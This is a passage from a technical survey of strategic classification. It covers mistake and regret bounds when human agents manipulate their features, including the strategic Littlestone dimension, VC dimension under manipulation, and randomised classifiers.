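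If the firm could predict agents' beliefs about its rule, it could include their mistaken responses in the induced classifier and learn from a sample in the usual way. But a firm that keeps its rule secret usually does not know these beliefs, so secrecy leaves it with less information too.

### Guessing from past classifiers

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study an online setting where agents know the classifiers from earlier rounds but not the current one, as when universities publish only past cutoffs. Agents rate each option by a weighted average of how past classifiers labeled it, with weights of 1, γ, γ² and so on from the most recent classifier backward, and present an option with the highest rating. They respond to the latest classifier when γ is close to 0 and to the average of all past classifiers when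 γ is close to 1.

When the learner publishes its classifier, the best mistake bound for deterministic learners is of order d_L·k, up to a logarithmic factor. With hidden classifiers, Shao and colleagues prove a bound that is larger by a factor of order k_in/(1 − γ), also up to a logarithmic factor, where k_in is the largest number of feature vectors that agents can change into the same one. If the class H is small, another algorithm does better, making at most 2|H| mistakes.

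The factor k_in arises because rejected agents no longer reveal their true features. An agent that knows it cannot be accepted stays where it is, but one that is guessing may move and still be rejected. Shao and colleagues show this with a tree that has a root, k_in middle nodes and k leaves below each middle node. Each classifier accepts one leaf. If the learner rejects everything, it rejects a qualified agent at the middle node above the correct leaf. If that agent stays where it is, the learner knows which branch to search and has only k leaves left to try. If the agent moves to the root, the learner learns nothing and may have to try all k·k_in leaves. The same problem can occur with a public classifier if agents who cannot be accepted move anyway.

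The factor 1/(1 − γ) arises because agents keep responding to old classifiers. The learner therefore changes its classifier only after several mistakes, so that the current one has at least two-thirds of the weight in the agents' average. Any option the current classifier accepts then has a higher rating than any option it rejects. The learner waits for three mistakes before each update when γ = 0.5 and for 12 when γ = 0.9.

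Shao and colleagues construct a class for which a learner that publishes its classifier makes only one mistake. The learner begins by accepting the left of two options in every part of the graph, and its one mistake reveals the part where the right option is correct. If the classifier is hidden, agents in that part keep choosing the left option for a number of rounds proportional to 1/(1 − γ) after the learner has switched. Any deterministic learner for this class must then make on the order of 1/(1 − γ) or |H| mistakes, whichever is smaller. Each of the two factors is necessary in some cases, but Shao and colleagues leave open whether both can be necessary in the same case.

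These bounds are for the realizable case, so they do not cover examples like the capped lender, where secrecy helps because every permitted rule is bad.

The learner can do worse still if agents experiment. Many standard learning algorithms usually choose the option with the best record but sometimes try another. Shao and colleagues consider agents that use two of them, multiplicative weights and ε-greedy, with their usual settings. They construct a case with two classifiers and three feature vectors in which the learner's mistakes grow at least in proportion to √T, so no finite mistake bound exists. For the first half of the rounds, the adversary sends agents whom either classifier would admit. It then makes the option with the weaker record the correct one. Even after the learner has found the perfect classifier, some agents choose the wrong option, and the learner rejects them although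 they are qualified.

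## 2024 to 2026: which classes can be learned in each setting

Most of the bounds so far grow with k, the largest number of alternatives any agent has. If applicants can report any income, or raise a score by any fraction of a point, k is infinite and these bounds guarantee nothing. Some of these problems are still easy. For example, the 2023 work showed that if every agent can present any features, a learner need not make more than one mistake. Since 2024, researchers have looked for quantities that separate such easy cases from the impossible ones. They again assume that agents know the classifier and, in most results, that the learner knows the manipulation graph.

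### An exact mistake bound

In *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (2024), Ahmadi and colleagues find the exact number of mistakes an adversary can force the best deterministic online learner to make, for any class and any known graph. As in the theory without manipulation, this number is the depth of a tree that describes the adversary's plan. Without manipulation, each node has two branches because a learner can get a point wrong in two ways. With manipulation, a node can have more because the learner may see a wrongly accepted agent at any of several points.

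Each node of the strategic tree holds a feature vector x. Its branches are the mistakes the learner could observe when an agent at x arrives:

- one branch for a wrong rejection, which the learner sees at x, because an agent that cannot get in does not move;
- one branch for a wrong acceptance at each feature vector that an agent at x can present, including x itself.

A node with k alternatives therefore has k + 2 branches. The strategic Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree in which, for every path from top to bottom, some classifier h in the class fits all the mistakes on the path. To fit a wrong rejection at x, the induced classifier h̃ must accept x. To fit a wrong acceptance at v, h̃ must reject at least one of the points from which an agent can present v.

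The two rules differ because a rejected agent shows its true features, while an agent accepted at v may have started at any point that can reach v. In the second case, the learner knows only that the perfect classifier rejects agents that start at one of those points.

The star graph, where each classifier accepts a single leaf, shows how much this matters. With three leaves and the centre at the top of the tree, the branches are:

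| Mistake the learner sees | Classifiers that fit |
|---|---|
| Qualified agent rejected at the centre | h₁, h₂, h₃ |
| Unqualified agent accepted at the centre | h₁, h₂, h₃ |
| Unqualified agent accepted at leaf 1 | h₂, h₃ |
| Unqualified agent accepted at leaf 2 | h₁, h₃ |
| Unqualified agent accepted at leaf 3 | h₁, h₂ |

At least two classifiers remain on every branch. If the next node also holds the centre, at least one classifier remains on every branch below it, so the tree has depth 2. For a graph of this kind with k leaves, the same construction gives depth k − 1, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force.

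### Why the depth is exact

An adversary can use any tree of depth d to force d mistakes. At each node x, starting from the root, it looks at the classifier the learner has published. If that classifier rejects everything within reach of x, the adversary sends a qualified agent from x and follows the branch for a wrong rejection. If the classifier accepts some v within reach, the adversary follows the branch for a wrong acceptance at v. It can wait to choose this agent's true features because the learner sees only v. At the bottom of the tree, some classifier h fits the whole path. For each wrong acceptance, h̃ rejects at least one point that can reach v, and the adversary makes that point the agent's true features. The sequence is then realizable, although the learner erred in every round.

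The argument works only if the agent presents v even when it has other accepted options or the classifier already accepts its true features. Ahmadi and colleagues allow this because their agents choose whichever accepted option is worst for the learner, and may choose differently from round to round. If agents instead follow a fixed rule, such as keeping their true features when those are already accepted, the dimension is still an upper bound on the best learner's mistakes, but that learner might make fewer.

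The matching learner is the Strategic Standard Optimal Algorithm. It keeps a list of the classifiers that fit all its mistakes so far, and it accepts a point v exactly when a wrong acceptance at v would lower the list's strategic Littlestone dimension, d. A wrong acceptance therefore lowers the dimension by design. A wrong rejection at x means that the learner rejected every point within reach of x, so for each such point v, the classifiers that fit a wrong acceptance at v have a tree of depth d. If the classifiers that fit the wrong rejection had one too, the adversary could join all these trees under x to get a tree of depth d + 1, contradicting the definition of d. So every mistake lowers the dimension by at least one, and the learner makes at most d mistakes.

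Like the biased majority vote, the algorithm rejects the centre of the star and accepts every leaf whose classifier is still on the list.

When every agent can present any feature vector, the tree has depth 1, even with infinitely many feature vectors. Suppose H contains every possible classifier. A wrong acceptance, whichever feature vector the learner observes, leaves only the classifier that rejects all agents, and a wrong rejection rules out only that classifier. No classifier is consistent with both kinds of mistake, so no tree has depth 2.

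The dimension also handles graphs that are dense in one place and sparse in another. For example, a graph might consist of a star with ten leaves and a separate group of a million feature vectors, all within reach of one another, where H combines any star classifier with any rule on the group. An adversary can force nine mistakes on the star and one on the group, so the dimension is 10. The 2023 bound of (k+2) ln|H| is about 700 billion, because it multiplies the number of alternatives in the dense part by the logarithm of the size of the whole class.

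If the star has infinitely many leaves, the dimension is infinite and no deterministic learner has a finite mistake bound. The dimension therefore determines which problems a deterministic learner can solve online, and how well. It may be hard to compute, because the algorithm needs the dimension of a different list of classifiers for each feature vector it considers. Nobody has found an exact counterpart for randomized learners, and the bounds of Hutton and colleagues still depend on k.

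### Imperfect classifiers and unknown graphs

In the agnostic case, Ahmadi and colleagues bound the number of mistakes by a quantity of order

k · (OPT + d_S · (log T + log k_in)),

where d_S is the strategic Littlestone dimension and k_in is the largest number of feature vectors that agents can change into the same one. Their learner runs many copies of the Strategic Standard Optimal Algorithm and combines them by a biased weighted vote. The difficulty is that agents respond to the result of the vote, so a copy does not see how they would have responded to its own classifier. Each copy therefore guesses in advance in which rounds it will err, at most d_S of them, and where the agent in each of those rounds came from. One copy guesses right for the best classifier in H, and it makes at most d_S more mistakes than that classifier. There are roughly (T · k_in)^d_S copies, and the vote pays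 for the logarithm of their number.

Because of the factor k, the bound is still infinite when agents have unlimited options, even if the problem is easy. For example, if everyone can present anything, a learner can publish whichever of "accept everyone" and "reject everyone" has made fewer mistakes so far, and it will make at most 2 · OPT + 1 mistakes. For the star, deterministic learners cannot avoid a factor of k in front of OPT. Ahmadi and colleagues leave open whether the factor in front of d_S is ever necessary.

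They extend the method to a learner that knows only that the true graph belongs to a family G. Cohen and colleagues had needed to see each agent's true features first to do well in this situation, but here the learner sees only the features that agents present. Each copy now also guesses the graph. The vote uses the union of all the graphs, which contains some false edges, but the biased vote tolerates those. The bound becomes

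k_U · (OPT + d_G · (log T + log k_in) + log|G|),

up to a constant, where k_U is the largest number of alternatives in the union and d_G the largest strategic Littlestone dimension for any graph in the family.

The mistake bound depends on how much the graphs overlap. For a lender who does not know whether applicants can add up to 10 points or up to 12, the union is the 12-point graph, and k_U is 12. In the hard case from Cohen and colleagues, with n graphs and n classifiers, no agent has more than two alternatives in any one graph, but some agent has about n in the union. The bound is then of order n, up to logarithms, which is close to optimal because an adversary can force n − 1 mistakes.

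If no graph in the family is right for every agent, the learner's bound grows with the number of agents whose options the best graph gets wrong, multiplied by k_U and a logarithm. The learner doesn't need to know the number of such agents in advance. It starts with a low guess, and whenever it makes too many mistakes, it doubles the guess and restarts.

### Non-linear classifiers

In the offline setting, the VC dimension of the induced class already determines the sample complexity, so no new dimension was needed. It was unclear when that dimension is finite if agents can choose among infinitely many manipulations. For linear classifiers in d dimensions, when all agents can move the same distance, it is d + 1, the same as without manipulation. *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld, 2025) studies how manipulation affects non-linear classifiers.

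If agents can move up to a distance α, the classifier induced by h accepts every point within α of a point that h accepts. A straight boundary shifts by α and stays straight, but a curved one changes shape as the accepted region grows. A rejected region that fits inside a ball of radius α disappears, because every agent in it can move to an accepted point. Every accepted region contains a ball of radius α, because even if h accepts only one point, all agents within α can move to it.

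Some boundaries are therefore impossible for any learner to achieve. A large enough neural network can approximate any boundary when nobody manipulates, but if agents can move a distance of up to α, no network can accept only the agents within 0.9α of some point. Suppose agents have whole-number scores, alternately qualified and unqualified, and can move up to 10 points in either direction. Every stretch of accepted scores is then at least 20 points wide and contains at most one more qualified score than unqualified ones. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld prove that no rule can be more accurate than 1/2 + 1/⌊2α + 1⌋, which is about 55% here, although a rule could be perfectly accurate without manipulation.

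Manipulation can lower the VC dimension as well as raise it. Suppose features are points in a plane, agents can move up to 0.4, and each classifier accepts everything except discs of radius 0.39 around some set of grid points one unit apart. Without manipulation, these classifiers can label the grid points in every possible way, so the VC dimension is infinite. With manipulation, every agent inside a disc steps out, so all the classifiers accept everybody and the VC dimension is 0. Because the classifiers are then equally good, the learner needs no data to match the best one in the class.

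Such a fall cannot happen in a class of finite VC dimension that contains every stretched copy of its classifiers, such as the polynomial classifiers or most neural networks. If the class shatters a set of points, we can stretch the points and classifiers together until every point a classifier rejects is more than α from the region it accepts. Nobody then moves, so the induced class shatters the stretched set.

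Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld also bounded the VC dimension with manipulation for classifiers that accept the inside of a polytope (a polygon, in two dimensions) with q corners. It is at most of order q·d² log q, where d is the number of features, and the known bound without manipulation has the same order. They looked for a learnable class that manipulation by a fixed distance makes unlearnable, found none, and conjectured that none exists.

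### A class on a line that manipulation makes unlearnable

Filmus and colleagues disproved the conjecture in 2026. Earlier examples of unlearnable classes gave different agents very different sets of options, but in the new example every agent can move the same distance along a line. A small version has four classifiers, one for each subset of {1, 2}, and agents who can move up to 1/3.

| Subset | Points the classifier accepts | Agent at 4/3 | Agent at 7/3 |
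|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | out | out |
| {1} | 1.1 | in | out |
| {2} | 2.01 | out | in |
| {1, 2} | 1.11 and 2.11 | in | in |

An agent at 4/3 can reach any point from 1 to 5/3, and an agent at 7/3 can reach any point from 2 to 8/3. Different classifiers accept points with different decimals, so no two accept the same point. The whole number before the decimals determines which agent can reach a point.

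No two classifiers in H accept the same point, so H has VC dimension 1. The induced class produces all four labelings of the points 4/3 and 7/3, so its VC dimension is 2. The same construction with the subsets of {1, …, n} gives 2ⁿ classifiers and an induced VC dimension of n. Filmus and colleagues combine these into a single class by placing a version for every n, and for every range of distances, on separate stretches of the line. This class still has VC dimension 1, but its induced class has infinite VC dimension for every distance agents might be able to move.

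Without manipulation, this class is also easy to learn online. A learner can reject everything until its first mistake, which identifies the right classifier because only one classifier accepts that point. With manipulation, an adversary can force any number of mistakes by sending agents from the shattered points one at a time and declaring each decision wrong. The same argument works for any class, so the VC dimension of the induced class is at most the strategic Littlestone dimension.

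The reverse can fail badly, as four cases with unlimited options show.

| Class and manipulation | VC dimension of the induced class (offline) | Strategic Littlestone dimension (online) |
|---|---|---|
| All classifiers, agents can present anything | 1 | 1 |
| Star with infinitely many leaves | 1 | infinite |
| Real-valued thresholds, scores can rise by up to 10 | 1 | infinite |
| The class of Filmus and colleagues | infinite | infinite |

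### Classes that stay learnable

The counterexample works because the decimals of the accepted points can encode anything. Filmus and colleagues therefore require that one fixed formula describe all the classifiers and another describe the points each agent can reach. The formulas may use real constants, arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials, logarithms, and the quantifiers "for every" and "there exists". The classifiers differ only in the values of p parameters. A threshold rule, x ≥ t, has one parameter, and a linear classifier on d features has d + 1. Under these conditions, the induced class has finite VC dimension.

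The proof starts from how manipulation changes a classifier's formula. An agent is accepted exactly when there exists an accepted point within its reach, so the induced classifier also has a formula, with the same p parameters and one extra "there exists". Sometimes this quantifier is easy to remove. If applicants can add up to 10 points, "there exists a score x′ ≤ x + 10 with x′ ≥ t" means the same as x + 10 ≥ t. The logician Alfred Tarski proved in 1951 that quantifiers can always be removed from formulas that use only arithmetic and comparisons.

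Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that, on a line, formulas with exponentials can describe only finite collections of points and intervals, so they cannot describe a pattern that repeats forever. Later work in logic used this property to show that a class defined by such formulas with p parameters can label m points in at most C · mᵖ ways, for some constant C. Since 2ᵐ eventually exceeds this limit, the class cannot shatter arbitrarily large sets.

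In the realizable case, a learner that minimises strategic errors on its sample then needs at most on the order of

(p log(1/ε) + log(1/δ) + K)/ε

samples. The constant K depends on the class and on the agents' options, and Wilkie's proof gives no way to calculate it. For small ε it matters little, because the first term dominates and depends only on the number of parameters.

Filmus and colleagues also give explicit bounds for narrower families of formulas. If the formulas use only arithmetic and comparisons, without quantifiers, the VC dimension of the induced class is at most of order

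p² · d · log D,

where D is the number of polynomials in the formulas times their highest degree. The logarithm is necessary. In the example with subsets of {1, …, n}, a formula can list all 2ⁿ classifiers, so log D is roughly n, and the VC dimension is n. The rest of the bound can be loose, however. For linear classifiers on ten features, p²d is already 1,210, while the true dimension is 11 if agents can move a fixed distance. A second explicit bound allows exponentials, logarithms and "there exists" but not "for every". It also grows with log D, multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of variables and exponentials in the formulas.

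The theorems cover polynomial classifiers, decision trees of limited depth and neural networks of fixed size with the usual activation functions. Agents' reach can be defined by any of the standard distances and can vary with their own features, so people with more money, for example, may be able to move further. Sundaram and colleagues showed that arbitrary differences in cost can make even linear classifiers unlearnable, but differences that are given by a formula in the features do not. Features can also be probability distributions over a finite set, such as the shares of a budget spent on different things, with the cost of a change measured by how much must move and how far.

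The guarantee fails for formulas that can pick out the whole numbers. Filmus and colleagues describe a class in which the classifier with whole-number parameter a accepts only the points y plus the fractional part of √2·a·y, for every whole number y except 0. For a suitable set of midpoints between whole numbers, the learner can choose a so that accepted points lie close to any chosen subset of the midpoints and far from the rest. The class has VC dimension 1, but if agents can move a fixed distance less than 1/2, the induced class has infinite VC dimension. Periodic costs cause the same problem. The theorem generally does not cover costs defined by an integral or by optimizing over infinitely many possibilities, unless they reduce to an explicit formula.

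The condition does not help an online learner. Real-valued thresholds have a very simple formula, but an adversary can still force unlimited mistakes by repeatedly choosing the midpoint of the interval where the threshold could still lie.

A finite sample size does not make the best classifier easy to find either. To compute a candidate's strategic loss, the learner must work out how each agent would respond, which is generally intractable for non-linear classifiers. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2026) approximates the response by searching for the lowest-cost features that the classifier accepts, within a cost limit. The search uses gradients, so it is guaranteed to find the true response only if it cannot get stuck at a local optimum. Classifiers trained this way were more accurate after manipulation on common datasets. The method checks that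 each move it finds is within the cost limit and gets the agent accepted, so it can err only by missing moves. If it misses a move that an unqualified agent would make, the learner underestimates how often its classifier will be wrong.

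## 2023 to 2026: what randomisation changes

An adversary can exploit a deterministic online learner because it can work out which classifier the learner will publish next. Drawing the classifier at random makes the learner harder to exploit, but agents respond to the randomisation too, and the result depends on whether they see the drawn classifier before they act. Offline, randomising helps only if they don't see it first, whereas online the learner has much better guarantees if they do.

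### Lotteries that nobody wants to game

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) shows that a lottery over classifiers can beat the best fixed classifier on a given population when agents manipulate. Without manipulation it cannot, because its error rate is an average of the error rates of the classifiers in the lottery. In the paper's model, agents have a single feature, value acceptance at 1, and know the probability of acceptance at each feature value but not the outcome of the draw.

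In the simplest example, half the agents are unqualified and have feature value 1, and the other half are qualified and have value 2. Moving from 1 to 2 costs 0.5. If the learner accepts only value 2, the unqualified agents move there and it accepts everyone. Every other fixed rule also treats all agents alike, so no fixed rule is right more than half the time. If the learner instead always accepts value 2 and accepts value 1 with probability 0.5, moving raises an unqualified agent's chance of acceptance by 0.5. This equals the cost of moving, so the agent stays. The learner is then right about every qualified agent and half of the unqualified ones, so its accuracy is 75%.

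The same idea helps the lender whose regulator forbids thresholds above 65. Suppose each extra point on a score costs an applicant 9.5% of the value of a loan, so that buying 10 points is worthwhile but buying 11 is not. A fixed threshold of 65 then admits the unqualified applicants who score from 55 to 59. The lender could instead draw the threshold at random, so that an applicant with 65 points is certain of a loan and the chance falls by 9 percentage points for every point below that. Nobody would then buy points, because each would cost more than the added chance of a loan is worth. With 100 applicants at every score, the fixed threshold produces 500 errors and the random threshold about 276. Without the regulator's cap, a fixed threshold of 70 would produce no errors, so randomising would not help.

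Braverman and Garg also ask which lottery is best if the learner cares about the effort of qualified agents as well as accuracy. They define efficiency as accuracy minus the manipulation costs of qualified agents, and prove that some lottery with maximum efficiency gives no agent a reason to manipulate. In the proof, they start from any lottery and calculate the net value to an agent at x, which is the chance of acceptance after the agent's best move minus the cost of that move. The learner then offers this net value as the chance of acceptance at x itself. Agents now gain nothing by moving, as long as a direct move never costs more than a detour. Unqualified agents are accepted no more often than before. Qualified agents may be accepted less often, but the drop is at most the manipulation cost they previously incurred, so efficiency does not fall.

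The learner has to stick to the lottery it announced. In the example with two feature values, once all the agents have stayed where they are, the learner could get perfect accuracy by rejecting everyone at value 1. If agents expect that, they will move. Braverman and Garg prove that whenever a lottery is more accurate than every fixed rule, the learner could do better by switching to another rule once agents have responded to the lottery. The law may also require identical applicants to receive identical decisions.

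Noise in the features avoids both problems. Suppose the learner sees value 2 for every qualified agent and half of the unqualified agents, and value 1 for the other half. If it accepts everyone who appears as 2, an unqualified agent already has a 50% chance of acceptance, so moving is again not worth 0.5. This fixed rule is 75% accurate, and the learner has no reason to abandon it. A test score that depends partly on how a student slept is noisy in this way.

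Noise can also make decisions more equal. In another example, two groups are equally qualified but have different manipulation costs, and the learner must use one threshold for both. The most accurate threshold is closer to the one that suits the larger group, so the learner makes more errors on the smaller group, whether its manipulation cost is higher or lower. With enough noise, nobody in either group manipulates and the error rates are equal. For some costs, overall accuracy also rises.

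Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, extend the offline analysis to any class of classifiers and any kind of features. The best randomised classifier is never worse than the best deterministic one, since deterministic classifiers are a special case. The paper also describes when an even mixture of two classifiers is strictly better. One reason is that mixing can deter manipulation, because an agent may be willing to change its features for certain acceptance but not for a 50% chance of it. In one example, a cluster of qualified agents lies inside a ring of unqualified ones, and the classifiers are parabolas that can point in any direction. Every parabola has an error rate of 43%, while the best mixture of two has 34%.

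On three real data sets, mixtures of two decision trees were more accurate than the best single tree when manipulation was neither very easy nor very hard. Adding more trees helped little. Geary and Gouk also compared lotteries with keeping a fixed classifier secret. Secrecy sometimes worked better than a lottery when agents acted alone, but it lost its advantage once they pooled a few observations. Pooling does not help agents against a lottery, because past draws do not help predict the next one.

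### Two models of randomness online

In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, Ahmadi and colleagues distinguish two ways for an online learner to randomise. In both, the learner announces its probabilities, and the adversary sees them before picking an agent. In the fractional model, the agent also responds to the probabilities, and the learner draws the outcome afterwards, as in the offline work above. In the "randomized algorithms" model, the learner draws a classifier first, and the agent sees it and responds to it.

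Hiding the draw from the agent barely improves on a deterministic learner. The proof uses the star graph and its k single-leaf classifiers again. Suppose that agents can make one move for free. The adversary looks at the announced probabilities:

- If the centre has at least a 50% chance of acceptance, it sends an unqualified agent from any leaf.
- If the centre has less than that but some leaf has at least 50%, it sends an unqualified agent from that leaf.
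- If every point has less than 50%, it sends a qualified agent from the centre.

The learner errs with probability at least one half in every round, while at most one of the k classifiers errs. Over T rounds the learner makes at least T/2 mistakes on average and the best classifier makes OPT ≤ T/k, so the learner makes at least (k/2) · OPT mistakes. A deterministic learner on the same graph makes at least k · OPT mistakes. If k = 10 and the best classifier errs on 1% of agents, the adversary can force an error rate of 10% on deterministic learners and 5% on learners that hide their draws.

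Lotteries that nobody wants to game have the same problem. Suppose each move on the star costs slightly more than half the value of acceptance, and the learner accepts agents at the centre with probability 3/4 and agents at the leaves with probability 1/4. Nobody moves, but the learner misclassifies a qualified agent at the centre, or an unqualified agent at a leaf, a quarter of the time. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that no other choice of probabilities does better, which gives a lower bound of (k/4) · OPT. The deterministic biased vote from the same paper also achieves a multiple of k, so hidden draws can improve the result by at most a constant factor.

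Showing the draw to the agent makes a large difference. The table gives the chance of error for a learner that accepts one randomly chosen leaf of a star with ten leaves.

| Agent | Draw hidden | Draw revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, at the centre | 90% | 0% |
| Unqualified, at a leaf | 10% | 10% |

A qualified agent who cannot see the learner's random draw has to guess which leaf the learner will accept, and usually guesses wrong. If the draw is revealed, the agent goes to the accepted leaf. In both cases the adversary must choose the agent before the draw, so it cannot target the accepted leaf.

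Ahmadi and colleagues argue that the difference arises because the agents, unlike the adversary, do not always work against the learner. Qualified agents want the same outcome as the learner, and the learner can predict how all agents will respond to a classifier they can see. The learner therefore gains by hiding its random draw from the adversary and showing it to the agents. Ordinary online learning has no responding agents, so the learner loses nothing by hiding its choice for as long as possible. The result also fits Shao and colleagues' finding that a learner that conceals its classifiers can make more mistakes than one that publishes them.

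This is consistent with the offline results because the two settings use lotteries for different purposes. On a fixed population, a lottery with revealed draws has the average error rate of its classifiers, so it cannot beat the best of them. In the example with two feature values, it would be right only half the time. A lottery with hidden draws is right 75% of the time there, which is better than every fixed classifier, but on the star its error rate can be many times that of the best fixed classifier. Stackelberg regret compares the learner with the best fixed classifier, and the learner can guarantee small regret only if agents see the draw.

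### Three ways to learn from revealed draws

Even when agents see the draw, the learner does not see their true features, so it cannot always tell how the other classifiers would have done. It knows how the published classifier did and can infer a little more. For example, a classifier that agrees with the published one on every point within two moves of the reported features would have given the same result.

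Ahmadi and colleagues first ignore this extra information and use EXP3, which keeps a weight for each classifier. Each round, it draws a classifier with probability proportional to its weight and lowers that weight if the classifier errs. It divides each loss by the probability of drawing that classifier, to correct for drawing some classifiers more often. Its regret is of order √(T|H| ln|H|). Because it learns about only one classifier per round, it needs many more rounds when the class is large.

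Their other two algorithms accept everyone in some rounds, so the agent has no reason to manipulate and the learner can work out how every classifier would have done on that agent. If the adversary fixes the sequence of agents in advance, the learner can divide the T rounds into K blocks and accept everyone in one random round per block. Each classifier's loss in that round is an unbiased estimate of its error rate over the block. Accepting everyone adds at most K mistakes, and learning once per block gives regret of order T√(ln|H|/K). Choosing K to balance the two gives total regret of order T^(2/3) (ln|H|)^(1/3).

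An adversary that sees the learner's probabilities in each round could send an uninformative agent whenever the learner is about to accept everyone. The learner therefore accepts everyone with the same probability γ in every round. Since it learns only in these rounds, it divides the losses it observes by γ. A smaller γ reduces the mistakes made by accepting everyone but makes the loss estimates noisier. Choosing γ to balance these effects gives a regret of order T^(3/4) (ln(T|H|))^(1/4). With 10,000 agents and 1,000 classifiers, γ is about 0.2, so the learner accepts about one agent in five without looking at their features.

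Each of these regret bounds grows more slowly than T, and none depends on k. But the best possible regret without manipulation is of order √(T log|H|), and the 2023 paper left open whether a learner facing manipulation could match it and whether randomisation helps when a perfect classifier exists. Hutton and colleagues answer both questions in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*.

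### When some classifier is perfect

Randomising barely helps in ordinary online learning, but it greatly reduces mistakes on the star. Suppose the learner publishes a classifier chosen at random from the m that have not yet been ruled out. If the adversary sends an unqualified agent from a leaf whose classifier remains, the learner errs with probability 1/m. Whether or not it errs, it sees the agent at that leaf and can rule out the classifier. Qualified agents from the centre always get in, and a wrongly rejected agent from a leaf reveals the correct classifier. With 1,024 leaves, the expected number of mistakes is less than 1/1024 + 1/1023 + … + 1/2 + 1, or about 7.5, whereas an adversary can force 1,023 mistakes on any deterministic learner.

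For general graphs and finite classes, Hutton and colleagues mix two strategies. In most rounds the learner publishes a random surviving classifier. With a small probability p it accepts everyone, and then removes every classifier that would have erred on that agent. Let δ be the share of survivors that would err on the next agent. A random survivor errs with probability δ, while a round in which everyone gets in removes a share δ of the list. If δ is small, the learner is unlikely to err, and if δ is large, it will learn a lot when it next accepts everyone. Whatever the adversary does, the expected number of mistakes is at most

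pT + ln|H|/p.

With p = √(ln|H|/T), the mistake bound is 2√(T ln|H|). For 10,000 agents and 1,000 classifiers, the learner accepts everyone in about 263 of the 10,000 rounds and makes at most 526 mistakes on average.

For infinite classes, the learner replaces the list with the weighted experts of Cohen and colleagues and updates them only in rounds when it accepts everyone. The expected number of mistakes is then of order √(T · d_L · log k). With k = 1,024 and d_L = 5, as in the class built from five stars, the bound over 10,000 rounds is about 1,850 mistakes, while an adversary can force a deterministic learner to make 5,115. The randomised bound grows with T, unlike the deterministic bound of order d_L · k · log k, which is therefore lower once T exceeds about d_L · k² · log k.

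Hutton and colleagues prove that this growth is largely unavoidable. A learner that randomises does well on the star, so they needed a new graph, which has n starting points and n targets. An agent at starting point i can present every target except target i. Each classifier accepts one target. The adversary secretly picks a number i\* at random, makes the classifier for target i\* perfect, and sends unqualified agents from starting point i\*.

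If the learner accepts any target j other than i\*, the agent moves to j and is accepted. Agents from all but one of the starting points can reach j, so seeing the agent there tells the learner only that i\* is not j. If the learner accepts target i\*, the agent cannot move and the learner sees where it started. This is like guessing a number between 1 and n, with one mistake for each wrong guess. If the learner must choose from the class, its expected number of mistakes is on the order of n.

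A learner that may publish any rule could accept everyone once, see the agent at starting point i\*, and make only one mistake. To prevent this, Hutton and colleagues add three points to the graph, from which the adversary can send agents that every classifier in the class gets right but other rules can get wrong. One of these agents is unqualified and can present any starting point but no target. If the learner accepts starting points with a probability above about 1/√T, the adversary sends this agent instead, and the learner errs with at least that probability, making about √T mistakes over T rounds. If it accepts them less often, it needs about √T rounds to find i\* and errs in nearly all of them.

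Any learner therefore makes at least on the order of min{n, √T} mistakes on this graph. Combining d_L copies of it gives a lower bound of

min{√(T · d_L), d_L · k}.

Randomisation can therefore beat the deterministic lower bound of order d_L · k only if T is below about d_L · k². With k = 1,024 and d_L = 5, that threshold is about 5 million agents. In longer runs, some graphs force about as many mistakes on a randomised learner as on a deterministic one. The upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of √(log k) in short runs and log k in long ones.

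### When no classifier is perfect

The T^(3/4) algorithm learns only from rounds in which it accepts everyone, but rounds in which an agent is rejected also reveal that agent's true features. Whenever the learner sees true features, it can compute how every classifier would have done. For a finite class, Hutton and colleagues use both kinds of round to reduce the regret to the order of √(T log|H|).

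How often the learner sees a rejection depends on how much weight is on classifiers that would reject the agent. If classifiers with 40% of the total weight would reject the next agent, a classifier drawn according to the weights has a 40% chance of rejecting the agent and revealing its features. If classifiers with only 1% of the weight would reject the agent, a rejection is unlikely, but the learner has less to find out because classifiers with nearly all the weight agree.

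To make use of this, the algorithm measures each classifier against the rule that accepts everyone. A classifier that would accept the agent has a relative loss of 0. One that would reject the agent has a relative loss of 1 if the agent is qualified, and −1 if not. This subtracts the same amount from every classifier's loss, so the regret stays the same, but now only the classifiers that would reject the agent have anything to estimate. In each round the learner

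1. accepts everyone with a small probability ρ, and otherwise draws a classifier according to the weights;
2. if it sees the agent's true features, finds all the classifiers that would have rejected the agent;
3. estimates the relative loss of each of these as y/(a + ηy), where y is 1 for a qualified agent and −1 for an unqualified one, a is the probability that the learner would see the true features, and η = ρ/2;
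4. lowers the weight of classifiers with positive estimates and raises the weight of those with negative ones.

Every estimate is 0 in rounds that do not reveal the features. Dividing by a corrects for this on average. The small term ηy biases the estimates slightly downward, so they are unlikely to overstate the best classifier's loss by much.

With 10,000 agents and 1,000 classifiers, ρ is about 2.6%. If classifiers with 40% of the weight would reject the agent, a is about 0.42 and the learner multiplies what it observes by about 2.4. If classifiers with only 1% of the weight would reject the agent, the learner multiplies by about 20 when the agent is qualified and about 44 when the agent is unqualified, but these larger factors apply to only 1% of the weight. The weighted average of the squared estimates therefore has an expected value of at most 4, whichever agent the adversary sends.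 The T^(3/4) algorithm multiplies all the losses it observes by about 5 and has to accept everyone about eight times as often.

The regret is at most

2 ln|H|/η + 6ηT + ρT,

which is 8√(T ln|H|) for the best choice of η. It holds even against an adversary that adapts to the learner's past choices and sees its current probabilities. Since no learner can do better than the order of √(T log|H|) even without manipulation, the rate is optimal.

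The table compares the sizes of the four bounds for 10,000 agents and 1,000 classifiers, ignoring constants.

| Algorithm | Order of the regret | Size |
|---|---|---|
| EXP3 | √(T\|H\| ln\|H\|) | 8,311 |
| Accept everyone at random (any adversary) | T^(3/4) (ln(T\|H\|))^(1/4) | 2,004 |
| Accept everyone once per block (sequence fixed in advance) | T^(2/3) (ln\|H\|)^(1/3) | 884 |
| Hutton and colleagues (any adversary) | √(T ln\|H\|) | 263 |

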